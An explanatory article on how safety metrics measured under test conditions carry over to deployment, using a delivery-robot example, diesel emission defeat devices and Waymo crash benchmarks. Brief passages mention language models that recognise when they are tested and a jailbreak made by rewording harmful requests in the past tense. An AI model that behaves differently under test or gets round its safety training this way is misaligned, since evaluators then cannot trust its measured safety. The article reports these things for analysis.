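# How safety measurements made under narrow test conditions carry over to deployment

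## How a test result becomes a claim about deployment

A safety metric is a number that summarises how often, or how badly, a system fails, such as crashes per million miles, grams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre, or the share of a chatbot's answers that contain dangerous instructions. The test conditions are everything that testers hold fixed or sample only narrowly when they measure it, including the roads, the temperature, or the language and wording of a question. The people who rely on the number mostly care about the target conditions, the mix of circumstances in which the system will run once people use it. For example, a city that lets driverless taxis onto its streets wants to know about crashes on those streets, at the hours when its residents travel.

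Going from the one to the other is an inference, and it can fail even when nobody made a mistake in the test. The property at stake is external validity: the degree to which a result holds for settings, populations and times other than those tested. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, take a scheme of four kinds of validity from the social sciences and apply it to experiments on how to train large AI models. Three of their definitions also serve for tests of finished systems. Statistical validity concerns whether an estimate is reliable given a finite sample, external validity whether a finding generalises to the target, and construct validity whether the thing measured is the thing the question was about. (Internal validity, which concerns cause and effect, matters less for a plain failure rate.)

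### Measuring the wrong thing, or measuring in the wrong place

Construct validity and external validity are easy to confuse because a failure of either can look the same, with a good test score followed by disappointing results. According to an explainer from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, many AI safety metrics are proxies. Evaluators don't carry out a biological attack to test how much a model would contribute to one, so they measure something intermediate, such as whether access to the model shortens the time people need to draw up a plan in a hypothetical scenario. That measurement could have excellent external validity, with identical results in every country and with every kind of participant, and still be weak evidence of whether anyone could carry out the plan.

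Conversely, a test can measure the right thing but leave it uncertain how well a system will work in deployment. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, give the example of software that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Doctors define the disease clinically and it leaves visible signs, so there is a good explanation of why the photographs measure it. But image quality and patients vary, so it remains uncertain whether the software can guide referrals in a given clinic. Resolving this requires trials in more settings, which would not fix a planning-time test that uses the wrong proxy.

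### The deployment rate as a weighted sum

Suppose the metric is the right one, and imagine a delivery robot that drives along pavements. A trip counts as a failure if staff have to go out and rescue the robot. It fails on 1% of trips in dry daylight, 2% in daytime rain and 10% at night. Its makers test it mostly in dry daylight, but customers order in all weathers and in the evening.

Over any period, the failure rate is a sum across conditions:

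deployment rate = Σ (share of deployment in the condition) × (failure rate in the condition)

The test rate is the same sum with the test's shares in place of the deployment shares.

| Condition | Failure rate | Share of test | Share of deployment | Adds to test rate | Adds to deployment rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry daylight | 1% | 90% | 50% | 0.90 pp | 0.50 pp |
| Daytime rain | 2% | 9% | 30% | 0.18 pp | 0.60 pp |
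| Night | 10% | 1% | 20% | 0.10 pp | 2.00 pp |
| All trips | | 100% | 100% | 1.18% | 3.10% |

Percentage points (pp) measure the difference between two percentages. The robot is the same in both columns, but customers see failures more than two and a half times as often as the testers did. Almost all of the difference comes from night trips.

Such a gap opens only if failure rates differ between conditions and the share of trips in each condition shifts in a way that is related to those rates. If the robot had failed on 2% of trips in every kind of weather, its makers could have measured that rate in any of them. Degtiar and Rose (2021), in *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability*, describe the same two requirements in medical trials, where a trial misleads about the wider population if the treatment's effect varies between patients and is related to how likely they were to enrol.

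The between-condition variance measures how much the true rates differ across conditions. In the example, the standard deviation of the three rates, weighted by each condition's share of deployment, is about 3.5 pp, which is larger than the deployment rate itself. This variance depends on the robot and the world it operates in, not on how many trips the makers ran.

Sampling error is the uncertainty that comes from testing only a finite number of cases under fixed conditions. If the makers ran 10,000 test trips and saw 118 failures, the measured failure rate would be 1.18%, with a standard error of √(0.0118 × 0.9882 / 10,000), or about 0.11 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors either way, would be roughly 0.97% to 1.39%. The true deployment rate of 3.1% is far outside that interval.

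There is no error in that calculation. The interval describes the rate that the makers would find if they went on for ever with the same mix of 90% dry daylight, 9% rain and 1% night. A million trips with that mix would narrow it to about 1.16% to 1.20%, which pins down 1.18% very firmly and takes the makers no closer to 3.1%. Extra cases shrink sampling error only, while the gap comes from the shares. (For the rate in a single condition not yet seen, such as a new town, the appropriate range is a prediction interval, which also has to allow for between-condition variance.)

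The same limit applies to published error bars for language models. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a statistical guide to such tests, assumes that the test questions are drawn at random from an infinite, unseen population of questions. *New Report* (2026), a summary of guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes this assumption explicit by distinguishing benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the test's fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is performance across the broader universe of similar questions. Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they account for the random selection of questions, so two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

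This is a more honest way to report sampling error, but the "similar" questions are similar to those in the benchmark. If the benchmark covers only favorable conditions, so does the larger set of questions it is taken to represent.

### Five ways a result can fail to carry over

A changed mix is the simplest way for a test result to mislead about deployment, and there are four others.

1. *The mix of conditions changes.* Every rate stays where it was, and the system meets the hard conditions more often than the test did.
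2. *The rate within a condition changes.* In the next town cyclists use the pavements after dark, and the robot's night-time failure rate rises from 10% to 15%. Mukundan and colleagues cite a medical instance: software for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays performed unevenly from one hospital to another, with evidence that such models could exploit information specific to the hospital. "A chest X-ray" was nominally the same condition throughout.
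3. *A condition was never tested.* It snows. The makers have no snow trips at all, so the sum contains a term with a share and no rate.
4. *The measuring instrument behaves differently.* During the test an engineer walks behind the robot and notes every failure, while in service the company counts only the failures that customers report. The recorded rate can fall while the true one rises. With language models the instrument is often a judge model, a second language model that scores the answers of the one under test, and its scoring may be stricter or laxer on one kind of answer than on another.
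5. *The system reacts to being tested.* If the robot's software drives more slowly whenever it picks up the radio beacon at the test site, the measured rates belong to a machine that customers never meet. Some language models can likewise recognise a test, an ability called evaluation awareness.

Several of these can act at once, and they can cancel each other out. So a deployment figure that matches the test figure is weak evidence that the test carried over, unless someone has compared the rates under each condition.

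### What reweighting assumes

If the makers know the rate in each condition and the deployment shares, they can calculate the weighted sum before deployment. This method, called reweighting, averages the measured rates using each condition's share of deployment instead of its share of the test. Demographers have used it for about a century and call it standardisation.

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, state the idea for causal effects. Researchers run a randomised trial in Los Angeles and estimate the effect of a treatment in each age group. They would like to know the effect in New York, where people are older on average. The natural formula is

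effect in New York = Σ (effect in that age group in Los Angeles) × (share of that age group in New York)

This has the same form as the robot's sum, with age groups as the conditions. It assumes that a 60-year-old in New York responds the same way as a 60-year-old in Los Angeles, which the trial cannot confirm.

Degtiar and Rose list the requirements for results to carry over in this way. They write about treatment effects, but the requirements apply directly to failure rates. Cases with the same recorded characteristics must have the same outcomes in the study and in the target population, which rules out a changed rate within a condition. Every kind of case in the target population must have had some chance of entering the study, which rules out the untested condition. Outcomes must be measured the same way in both places, which rules out the changed instrument. Being in the study must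 not itself alter the outcome, which rules out the system that reacts to the test. The user must also have the correct deployment shares. These requirements leave the changed mix, the only one of the five failures that reweighting repairs.

Reweighting also makes the estimate less precise. Only 100 of the robot's 10,000 test trips were at night, and about 10 of those failed. Reweighting gives the right central figure of 3.1%, but a rough 95% interval now runs from about 1.9% to 4.3%, and the 100 night trips account for more than nine-tenths of the variance. Extra testing would narrow the interval, provided it happened at night. If the makers had divided the same 10,000 trips equally among the three conditions, the interval would have been about 2.8% to 3.4%.

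No choice of weights can make up for a condition that was never tested. Suppose snow makes up 5% of deliveries and the other 95% keep their average failure rate of 3.1%. Without any information about snow, the overall rate could lie anywhere from 2.9%, if the robot never fails in snow, to 7.9%, if it always does. To narrow that range, the makers must either test in snow or assume something about how failures in snow relate to failures in rain. Degtiar and Rose mention modelling assumptions of this sort as a substitute for full coverage, but the estimate then depends on the model being accurate.

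The failure rate within a condition sometimes changes because the mix of situations within that condition has changed. If the robot fails at night mainly on busy pavements, and the makers recorded how busy each pavement was, they can split "night" into "night, quiet" and "night, busy" and reweight the results using these finer categories. This works only if they recorded the relevant factor and tested enough of both kinds.

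Adjusting for the wrong variable can make a result less accurate, as Pearl and Bareinboim show with a variation on their example. Suppose the Los Angeles study recorded language proficiency instead of age, and proficiency doesn't affect the outcome but is correlated with age, which does. Suppose also that proficiency differs between the two cities. If the cities have the same age distribution and New Yorkers learn the language earlier, the Los Angeles result applies unchanged, and reweighting it by proficiency would introduce an error. If New Yorkers are older, the unadjusted result may be badly wrong. The recorded data can be identical in both cases. Pearl and Bareinboim conclude that carrying a result over requires knowing why the populations differ, which statistics alone cannot establish. "Night" is a similar label to language proficiency. It stands for darkness, traffic and perhaps customers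 who give worse directions, and these may not occur together in the next town.

Researchers have begun to recommend reweighting for language models. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) reviews well-known benchmarks and notes that giving equal weight to every scenario in HELM, a broad suite of test scenarios, rarely matches deployment. It proposes publishing deployment-weighted scores where usage data exist. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) derives an estimator for such scores. It defines the target using the familiar assumption that the distribution of profiles may change between test and deployment, but the distribution of outcomes within each profile does not.

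How much the weights matter depends on what the score is for. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) reanalysed public results on MMLU, a test of 14,042 questions in 57 subjects, using different weightings, including one that gave extra weight to science and mathematics. The weighting changed the models' absolute scores but not their ranking, so it could matter little to someone choosing between models, at least for this data set. The change in absolute scores does matter for a safety claim, which is usually about a level, such as fewer than 2 failures in 100.

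### The evaluation gap

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed, uses the term "evaluation gap" for the failure of pre-deployment tests to reliably predict how useful or risky general-purpose AI will be in the real world. It gives three reasons for the gap. Many benchmarks lack construct validity, meaning they don't measure the capability they are meant to measure. A multiple-choice format, for instance, can let a model reach the right answer by a shortcut. Benchmark scores alone also predict real behaviour poorly. Finally, testers cannot foresee every way a model can fail. For example, rewording a harmful request in the past tense has been enough to get round some models' safety training.

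Bengio and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report* describes models that other researchers had trained to sound warm or empathetic. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. The report also cites a medical study in which models with strong benchmark results still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses in a set of more than 300,000 real interactions. That figure is the total number of interactions, so it doesn't show how often such responses occur. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) examines 28 documented deployments in education, healthcare and software engineering and finds that systems with strong benchmark results often failed to deliver reliable benefit, but so few cases can't show what proportion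 of all deployments fail this way.

Part of the gap between test results and behavior in deployment comes from leaving people out of the test. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) observes that most assessments examine a model in isolation, although real tasks have vague goals and involve interaction. Mukundan and colleagues describe a preregistered experiment with 1,298 participants and ten medical scenarios. The models did well when researchers tested them alone, without users typing the questions. Participants who used the models identified the relevant conditions less accurately than a control group relying on its usual resources, partly because users left out information and the models misread what they did say.

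Mukundan and colleagues question whether the formula's weights for open-ended chat can be found by collecting enough real conversations and estimating how common each kind is. Anyone can write down a probability distribution over all possible inputs, but that is no evidence that future users will follow it. Past conversations do not settle the question either, because what people type next depends on what the model answered, on the interface and on the work they are trying to do. The shares in the weighted sum are therefore partly a result of deploying the system. Pearl and Bareinboim describe the same problem in medicine, where the simple age formula fails if the variable used for weighting is affected by the treatment.

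Mukundan and colleagues do not take the objection to its extreme, which would count against every forecast, since all forecasts assume that something about the past will persist. They accept that a bounded workflow may support a defensible distribution of inputs. For example, a tool that only summarises discharge letters in one hospital receives a fairly stable stream of letters. For uses without such bounds, they recommend testing over plausible scenarios and making narrower claims. They want regulators to require developers to name the tasks, populations, languages, interfaces, tools and model versions that a claim covers, provide evidence connecting the tests to those boundaries, and monitor for changes after release.

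## Diesel cars and emissions tests run in mild weather

European emissions rules for diesel cars specified the test conditions precisely, but those conditions were milder than much of the weather in which people drive. Before a manufacturer can sell a new model in the European Union, a national authority must confirm that it meets the emission limits, a step called type approval. One limit covers nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that pollute roadside air and help form ozone and fine particles. For diesel cars, the limit was 180 milligrams per kilometre under the Euro 5 standard and 80 under its successor, Euro 6.

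For many years the approval test was the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC). A technician ran the car on rollers in a laboratory through four repeats of an urban speed pattern and one faster stretch. The laboratory air was between 20 and 30 °C. Grange, Farren and colleagues (2019), in *Strong Temperature Dependence for Light-Duty Diesel Vehicle NOx Emissions*, call this range a pragmatic choice because laboratories can hold it with little heating or cooling.

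Diesels were exempt from the separate low-temperature test, and nobody had to measure their NOx per kilometre in cold air. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *GSMB Invest* (2022), manufacturers had to show only that a diesel's NOx clean-up device warmed up within 400 seconds of a cold start at −7 °C, and to describe how the exhaust recirculation system behaved in the cold.

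### Why diesels emit more NOx in the cold

NOx forms when nitrogen and oxygen from the air combine in a very hot flame. Exhaust gas recirculation (EGR) reduces NOx by making the flame cooler. A valve sends part of the exhaust back into the engine's air intake, and this exhaust dilutes the oxygen and absorbs heat.

After-treatment removes NOx that has already formed. A lean NOx trap stores the gas on a coated surface until it fills up, and then the engine briefly burns extra fuel to turn the stored NOx into nitrogen. Selective catalytic reduction (SCR) uses ammonia, usually from an injected urea solution, to convert NOx into nitrogen and water over a catalyst. Manufacturers widely adopted both systems to meet Euro 6, while older diesels relied mainly on recirculation.

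In cold weather, recirculation can leave deposits in the valve and the cooler, and the valve may then stick. Many manufacturers therefore wrote software that reduced recirculation as the air got colder. The temperature range in which the system works fully is called a thermal window.

### What roadside measurements found

Grange and colleagues measured the effect in ordinary traffic in 2017 and 2018, using instruments at 26 sites in England, Scotland and Wales. Each instrument shone a beam across a single lane, through the exhaust plume of every passing vehicle, and measured the ratio of NOx to carbon dioxide in half a second. The researchers converted this ratio into grams of NOx per kilogram of fuel. They photographed each number plate to look up the vehicle's fuel type and Euro standard, and got the temperature from nearby weather stations.

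The dataset contains about 300,000 measurements from roughly 201,000 vehicles, taken at temperatures from 0.5 to 24.8 °C. A half-second measurement reveals little about any one car, but averages over many cars are informative. A car also had very little chance of detecting that it was being tested.

Diesel emissions averaged about 17 grams per kilogram of fuel near freezing and 6.3 grams at 25 °C, while emissions from petrol vehicles stayed almost the same. The table gives diesel cars' emissions as a multiple of their emissions at 20 °C, with one standard error.

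| Diesel cars | 15 °C | 10 °C | 5 °C | 0 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before Euro 6 | 1.20 ± 0.09 | 1.28 ± 0.07 | 1.44 ± 0.12 | 1.67 ± 0.37 |
| Euro 6, all | 1.32 ± 0.11 | 1.43 ± 0.09 | 1.51 ± 0.15 | 1.62 ± 0.45 |
| Euro 6 with NOx trap | 1.42 ± 0.14 | 1.68 ± 0.12 | 1.78 ± 0.23 | 1.82 ± 0.63 |
| Euro 6 with SCR | 1.11 ± 0.13 | 1.14 ± 0.10 | 1.48 ± 0.16 | 2.03 ± 0.49 |

The figures for 0 °C are the least certain, with a 95% interval for SCR cars of about 1.1 to 3.0. The figures for 5 °C are more certain, and every group emitted at least 40% more at that temperature than at 20 °C. Euro 6 cars had about the same relative increase as older ones, but they emitted much less NOx overall, so the increase polluted the air less.

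Cold weather also brings drier air and more engines that have not warmed up, and either could raise NOx. Grange and colleagues adjusted for humidity with a standard formula and found that humidity explained little, though they doubt that the formula suits modern engines. They could not tell whether a given engine was cold, but cold petrol engines emit extra carbon monoxide, and petrol vehicles emitted only slightly more of it on cold days. This suggests that few vehicles passed the instruments before warming up.

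Differences between manufacturers also suggest that design affects how much emissions rise in the cold. Among diesels older than Euro 6, every manufacturer's vehicles emitted more in the cold, but the increase ranged from 2.4 grams per kilogram for BMW to 9 for General Motors. If cold alone determined the increase, it should have varied less between manufacturers.

### The same car in Seville and in Oslo

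Grange and colleagues estimated the effect across Europe by applying their British curve to each place's average daytime temperatures. For Europe as a whole, diesels emitted an estimated 38% more NOx than they would have at 20 °C. The increase was smallest in the warmest areas, such as Seville. In London it was 30–45% over the year and 45–60% in winter, and in Oslo and the Baltic states it reached 75% in winter. A car model with a single approval certificate could therefore pollute far more in a cold region than in a warm one.

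This is a form of reweighting, and like the sum for the delivery robot, it assumes that conditions have the same effect in both places, so that a diesel at 3 °C emits as much in Norway as in England. It also assumes the British mix of vehicles. Grange and colleagues had no measurements below 0.5 °C, so for colder places they used the value at 0.5 °C. If emissions keep rising below that temperature, as they think likely, the estimate for Oslo is too low.

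Temperature also changes the estimated benefit of replacing old cars. Replacing a diesel older than Euro 6 with a Euro 6 car with SCR cuts NOx emissions by 7.3 grams per kilogram of fuel at 20 °C, 10.2 grams in a London winter and 11 grams in an Oslo winter. A city that relied on the 20 °C figure would underestimate the benefit of newer cars.

### The thermal window judgments

On 14 July 2022 the CJEU decided three Austrian cases in which buyers of Volkswagen diesels wanted their purchase contracts annulled. The cases concerned whether a manufacturer may program a car to control NOx fully only in mild weather. In *GSMB Invest*, the Austrian court reported that exhaust gas recirculation, which reduces NOx, worked fully only when the outside temperature was between 15 and 33 °C and the car was below 1,000 metres. Outside those limits, recirculation fell linearly to zero and NOx emissions rose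 above the legal limit.

Volkswagen had installed this software in a 2017 update. According to the CJEU's press release on the three cases, *Software in diesel vehicles which reduces the effectiveness of the emission control* (2022), the German vehicle authority had approved the update, which replaced earlier software that EU law prohibited.

EU law bans "defeat devices", meaning any element of design that senses temperature, speed or another parameter in order to adjust the emission controls, and that makes them less effective in conditions that can reasonably be expected in normal use. The software sensed temperature and altitude, so the dispute was over what counts as normal use.

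The dealer who sold the car argued, in essence, that "normal use" meant only use under the conditions of the approval test. The Court held that normal use means real driving conditions as they usually occur in the EU. The parties agreed that temperatures below 15 °C and roads above 1,000 metres are normal there, and the Austrian court had observed that in Germany and Austria the temperature is below 15 °C more often than not. The Court also cited the rule about cold starts at −7 °C as confirmation that the limits apply well below 15 °C. It concluded that the software was a defeat device.

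The dealer disputed the 15 °C figure. He said the software measured the air entering the engine, which is about 5 °C warmer than the air outside, so recirculation worked fully down to 10 °C outside and stopped only at −5 °C. The Court left this factual question to the Austrian court. But even on the dealer's figures, outside temperatures are below the 10 °C threshold for a large part of the year in Germany, where the annual average is 10.4 °C.

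The law allows a defeat device if it is needed to protect the engine against damage or accident and to operate the vehicle safely. The dealer and the German government relied on this exception. They argued that deposits could jam the recirculation valve without warning, and that a car might then lose power while overtaking. The dealer added that a blocked valve could set fire to the particulate filter and then the whole car.

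The Court read the exception narrowly. It held that the valve, the cooler and the filter are not part of the engine, and that clogging and ageing are foreseeable wear, not damage or an accident. A manufacturer would have to show that the engine faced an immediate risk serious enough to create a specific hazard on the road. It would also have to show that no other technical solution was available at the time of approval, and high costs would not be enough to justify the exception.

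The Court left the Austrian court to check whether such a risk existed. It added that even a device that met all these requirements would be unlawful if it operated for most of the year in normal driving, because the exception would then apply more often than the rule. This condition concerns how much of the time the emissions controls are weakened in use, so it depends on the climate as well as the car.

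Volkswagen said the ruling confirmed that its software was legal, Insurance Journal (2022) reported. In November 2022 the Court applied the same reasoning in a German case and allowed recognised environmental associations to challenge approvals in court. The software in that case reduced exhaust gas recirculation less, still running it at 85% between −9 and 11 °C, according to Agence Europe's *Dieselgate, CJEU confirms that an approved environmental association is entitled to challenge*.

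### Software that recognises the test

The earlier Volkswagen software, which the update replaced, responded to the approval test itself. A High Court judgment (UK Judiciary, 2020) sets out the car owners' complaint that a function kept NOx low during the test but switched off in normal driving. The CJEU ruled against software of this kind in December 2020. Sidley's *European Court of Justice Ruling on Defeat Devices in Diesel Vehicles* (2021) explains that a device that improves emission control during approval tests is prohibited even if the improvement occasionally occurs on the road.

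The law treats both kinds of software as defeat devices, but they cause different problems for predicting emissions. Suppose two cars each emit 80 mg/km in the laboratory at 23 °C. The first weakens its emission controls in cold air, and the second weakens them whenever it isn't being tested. If a technician repeats the laboratory test at 5 °C, only the first car's emissions rise, whereas driving on a road at 23 °C raises only the second car's.

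Laboratory tests at more temperatures would show the first car's emissions at those temperatures, and reweighting the results could then predict its emissions in Oslo. The same tests would never show what the second car emits on the road. Language models that can detect tests present the same problem.

After the Volkswagen scandal broke in 2015, the German, French and British authorities ran tests that help separate the two explanations. *Does the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC) Really Fail* (Degraeuwe and Weiss, 2017) summarises the results for 56 Euro 5 and 78 Euro 6 cars. Nearly all of them passed the official laboratory test. When the authorities then drove cars on the road with warm engines, following the same speed pattern, emissions averaged 809 mg/km for Euro 5 and 377 mg/km for Euro 6, about 4.5 and 4.7 times the limits.

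The manufacturers blamed the cold, since the road tests took place at 10 °C on average. But Grange and colleagues found that emissions at that temperature were only 1.28 times those at 20 °C for older diesels, and 1.43 times for Euro 6. Dividing the road emissions by those factors still leaves them at more than three times the limits. The calculation is rough, because these cars may have been more sensitive to cold than the British average, and roads differ from rollers in other ways. Still, it makes cold weather an unlikely explanation for most of the gap, though it doesn't prove that the cars recognised the test. On the road, 16% of the Euro 6 cars stayed below the 80 mg/km limit, so meeting it was technically possible.

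### On-road testing and the conformity factor

To remedy this, the EU added a test on public roads, the Real Driving Emissions (RDE) test. A driver takes the car through ordinary traffic with a portable measuring system attached to the exhaust. In the rules as first adopted, moderate conditions ran from 0 to 30 °C, and extended conditions covered −7 to 0 °C and 30 to 35 °C. Altitudes up to 700 metres counted as moderate, and those from 700 to 1,300 metres as extended. Testers divided emissions measured in extended conditions by 1.6 before comparing them with the limit.

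On the road, a car could also emit up to a fixed multiple of the 80 mg/km laboratory limit, called the conformity factor. The first stage of the rules, Euro 6d-TEMP, set it at 2.1, which allowed 168 mg/km. The next stage, Euro 6d, reduced it to 1.43, or about 114 mg/km, with the extra 0.43 allowing for error in the portable equipment. For a drive entirely at −5 °C, the conformity factor and the 1.6 allowance for cold together permitted 80 × 1.43 × 1.6, or about 183 mg/km.

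The wider test closed much of the gap that the laboratory test had left. It covered most European winter days, and without a fixed speed pattern, software had much less to recognise. Emissions could still rise sharply outside the test's limits. The study *On-road emissions of passenger cars beyond the boundary conditions* included three Euro 6d-TEMP diesels. Their median emissions were 34 mg/km on a city route but 318 mg/km in more dynamic driving, almost four times the laboratory limit. Seven diesels approved before on-road testing had a median of 617 mg/km in the dynamic tests, so the newer cars were cleaner in these tests too, although ten cars are too few to represent a fleet.

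The test also excludes temperatures below −7 °C, which are common in a Nordic winter. Portable equipment is practical only for a fairly small number of vehicles, so the test can miss cars whose emissions controls have worn out or been disabled by their owners.

### Euro 7 in late 2026

Euro 7, the next standard, applies to new types of cars and vans from 29 November 2026 and to all new ones from 29 November 2027, according to the European Parliament. The main exhaust limits are almost the same as under Euro 6. Origo's *Komoly felügyeletet kapnak az új autók, véget érhet az emissziós trükközés* (2026) reports that the new rules also require on-board monitoring, which tracks emissions while the car is in use and can alert drivers, mechanics and authorities to faults and abnormal levels. In principle, this collects evidence in the conditions where each car is driven, including those that no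 approval test covers. Its usefulness will depend on how accurate the sensors are and whether authorities act on the alerts.

Euro 7 also includes a dedicated low-temperature laboratory test, which the European Commission has proposed to remove. *Automotive Omnibus*, a paper from the European carmakers' association ACEA, quotes the Commission's reasoning that on-road testing already covers those temperatures. Member states were still negotiating the proposal in 2026 (Council of the EU, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026).

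The on-road rules cover cold weather, as the Commission says, and a car that passes in May must also pass if an authority tests it in January. But the rules also accept an approval drive on a mild day, so they produce a cold measurement only if somebody chooses to test in winter. A laboratory test at a fixed low temperature would guarantee one for every new type of car.

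## Robotaxi crash rates by city and hour

European regulators compare a diesel car's emissions with a fixed limit. No such limit exists for the crashes of a robotaxi, a taxi that drives itself with nobody at the wheel. Researchers compare robotaxis with human drivers instead and express the result as a ratio:

crash ratio = (robotaxi crashes per million miles) / (human crashes per million miles)

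A ratio of 0.32 means that the robotaxis crashed 68% less often per mile than human drivers. The denominator, called the human benchmark, depends on where and when the driving took place, as does the numerator. If a robotaxi company moves into a city where people drive more safely, its ratio rises even if its cars crash as often as before.

Most of the evidence on crash rates concerns Waymo. It opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and later expanded to San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin.

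Robotaxi and human crash rates should both count crashed vehicles, not collisions. Waymo's public safety page gives the example of two cars that each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one collision in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. Likewise, a robotaxi company records only its own cars' miles, not those of the cars they hit. In 2022, US police recorded about 1.9 collisions and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing a fleet's crash rate with the collision rate makes its risk relative to human drivers look almost twice as high as it is.

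### How human crash rates vary

In July 2026 Waymo announced two studies by its researchers of how much the human benchmark varies. The first, *High-Resolution Urban Fatal Crash Rate Benchmarks* by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, reports fatal crash rates in the 50 most populous urban areas of the United States. According to Waymo's announcement of the results, *Not All Miles are Equal*, drivers in Memphis were involved in fatal crashes on surface streets (roads other than freeways) 8.4 times as often per mile as drivers in Boston. A national average would overstate the risk in Boston about threefold and understate the risk in Memphis by about as much.

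Suppose a robotaxi had half the fatal crash rate of drivers in Memphis. If it kept exactly the same rate in Boston, it would have 4.2 times the fatal crash rate of drivers there. (Waymo's own fatal crashes are still too rare for a direct comparison, so the study only provides benchmarks for later use.)

Crash rates also vary by road type. Across the 50 areas, the fatal crash rate was 2.3 times as high on surface streets as on freeways. A fleet that stays off freeways therefore looks worse than it should when compared with an average for all roads, and a fleet that starts using freeways needs a new benchmark. That benchmark also has to be local, because *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*, which provides benchmarks for several urban areas, found that freeway crash rates differ greatly between cities.

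The second study, *Do Time of Day and Day of Week Matter*, examined crash rates by hour. Police records show when crashes happen, but calculating a rate also requires the number of miles driven at that hour, which public statistics do not usually give. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues therefore combined state crash and mileage data for 2023 with detailed traffic volumes from Inrix, a traffic data company. They covered the counties that contain Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin.

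Human crash rates peaked between midnight and 3:59 am, at 2.00 to 4.82 times the overall average on weekdays and 2.67 to 6.23 times on weekends, depending on the place and the minimum crash severity counted. Those hours barely affect the overall average because humans drive only 1.5% of their miles then. Waymo's cars drive about four times as large a share of their miles overnight.

Adjusting for time of day can raise the human crash rate used as a benchmark. Suppose crashes per mile are four times as frequent as average in the small hours, and a fleet drives 6% of its miles then, compared with 1.5% for the average driver. People who drove on the fleet's schedule would crash about 14% more often per mile than the average driver. Waymo's cars also drive more than most people do in dense districts, where crashes are more frequent. When Scanlon and colleagues matched both place and time, the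 benchmark was 1.41 to 1.71 times the unadjusted one.

Over 127 million driverless miles up to September 2025, Waymo's rate of crashes with any reported injury was 82% lower than the matched benchmark (95% interval 77% to 88%). The rate was 86% lower (80% to 93%) for crashes in which an airbag deployed and 90% lower (78% to 100%) for those with serious or fatal injuries. The matching works in Waymo's favour, but the reduction in crashes with any reported injury would still have been large without it, at roughly 69% to 75%.

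The matched benchmark compares a Waymo with the people who drive on the same streets at the same hour. Late at night, more of those drivers are drunk or tired, which makes the streets harder for a robotaxi to drive on but also makes the human crash rate easier to beat. A passenger choosing between a Waymo and a taxi with a sober professional driver would want a different benchmark. Waymo knows of no public data on taxi or ride-hailing crashes and mileage that would provide one across a wide range of crash types.

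### How IIHS arrived at 64 crashes

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American insurers, published its own comparison, *Rise of the Machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), as a preprint in July 2026. It covers about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024.

Robotaxi and human crash rates have been hard to compare, mainly because companies and people report different crashes. Since 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles. Until June 2025, the rule covered almost any physical contact, including a car scraping its underside while entering a parking lot. Human drivers, by contrast, left more than half of all US crashes in 2019 unreported to the police.

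Teoh and colleagues began with 1,692 company reports from July 2021 to December 2024 and merged duplicates, which left 977 separate incidents. They then removed 239 that happened off public roads, were not crashes, or occurred while a human was driving. They also removed two whose narratives were too incomplete to use, which left 736.

The three authors read the written account of each incident and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors or company name. They always counted a crash as reportable if an airbag deployed. If someone complained of pain but left the scene, the authors judged that the crash would probably have gone unreported. Two authors had to agree on each decision, and all three discussed the cases still in dispute.

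Eighty incidents were coded as reportable, 79 as "maybe" and 577 as not reportable. Counting every "maybe" as reportable gave 159 crashes, 89 of which involved Waymo cars. The Waymo had no human driver in 64 of those 89. Only these 64 could be used to calculate a crash rate, because Waymo publishes mileage only for driverless operation.

The human crash data cover police-reported crashes in the same four urban areas and matching years, excluding freeways, which Waymo's driverless cars did not use at the time. Human drivers had about 900,000 crash involvements in 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million miles. Waymo had 64 in just under 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million. Waymo's rate was 0.32 times the human rate, with a 95% interval of 0.25 to 0.40.

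Like the delivery robot's interval, this one covers only sampling error. Nearly all of that error comes from the 64 Waymo crashes, so more human data would barely narrow the interval.

The reductions differed by type of crash. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers. They were hit from behind an estimated 40% less often, but the interval just includes no difference. For crashes with cyclists, the ratio of Waymo's rate to the human rate was 1.19, based on only three crashes (interval 0.38 to 3.69), so it is weak evidence about whether the cars are safer for cyclists than human drivers are.

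### Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin

The table gives the four cities, with rates per million miles.

| City | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate | Human rate | Waymo compared with humans | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower | 0.24 (0.16–0.34) |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower | 0.65 (0.42–0.96) |
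| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower | 0.29 (0.11–0.63) |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher | 1.04 (0.13–3.74) |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |

Teoh and colleagues published one interval for all four cities combined. The single-city intervals are additional calculations from their counts, using the Poisson distribution, the standard for rare events, and treating the human rates as exact.

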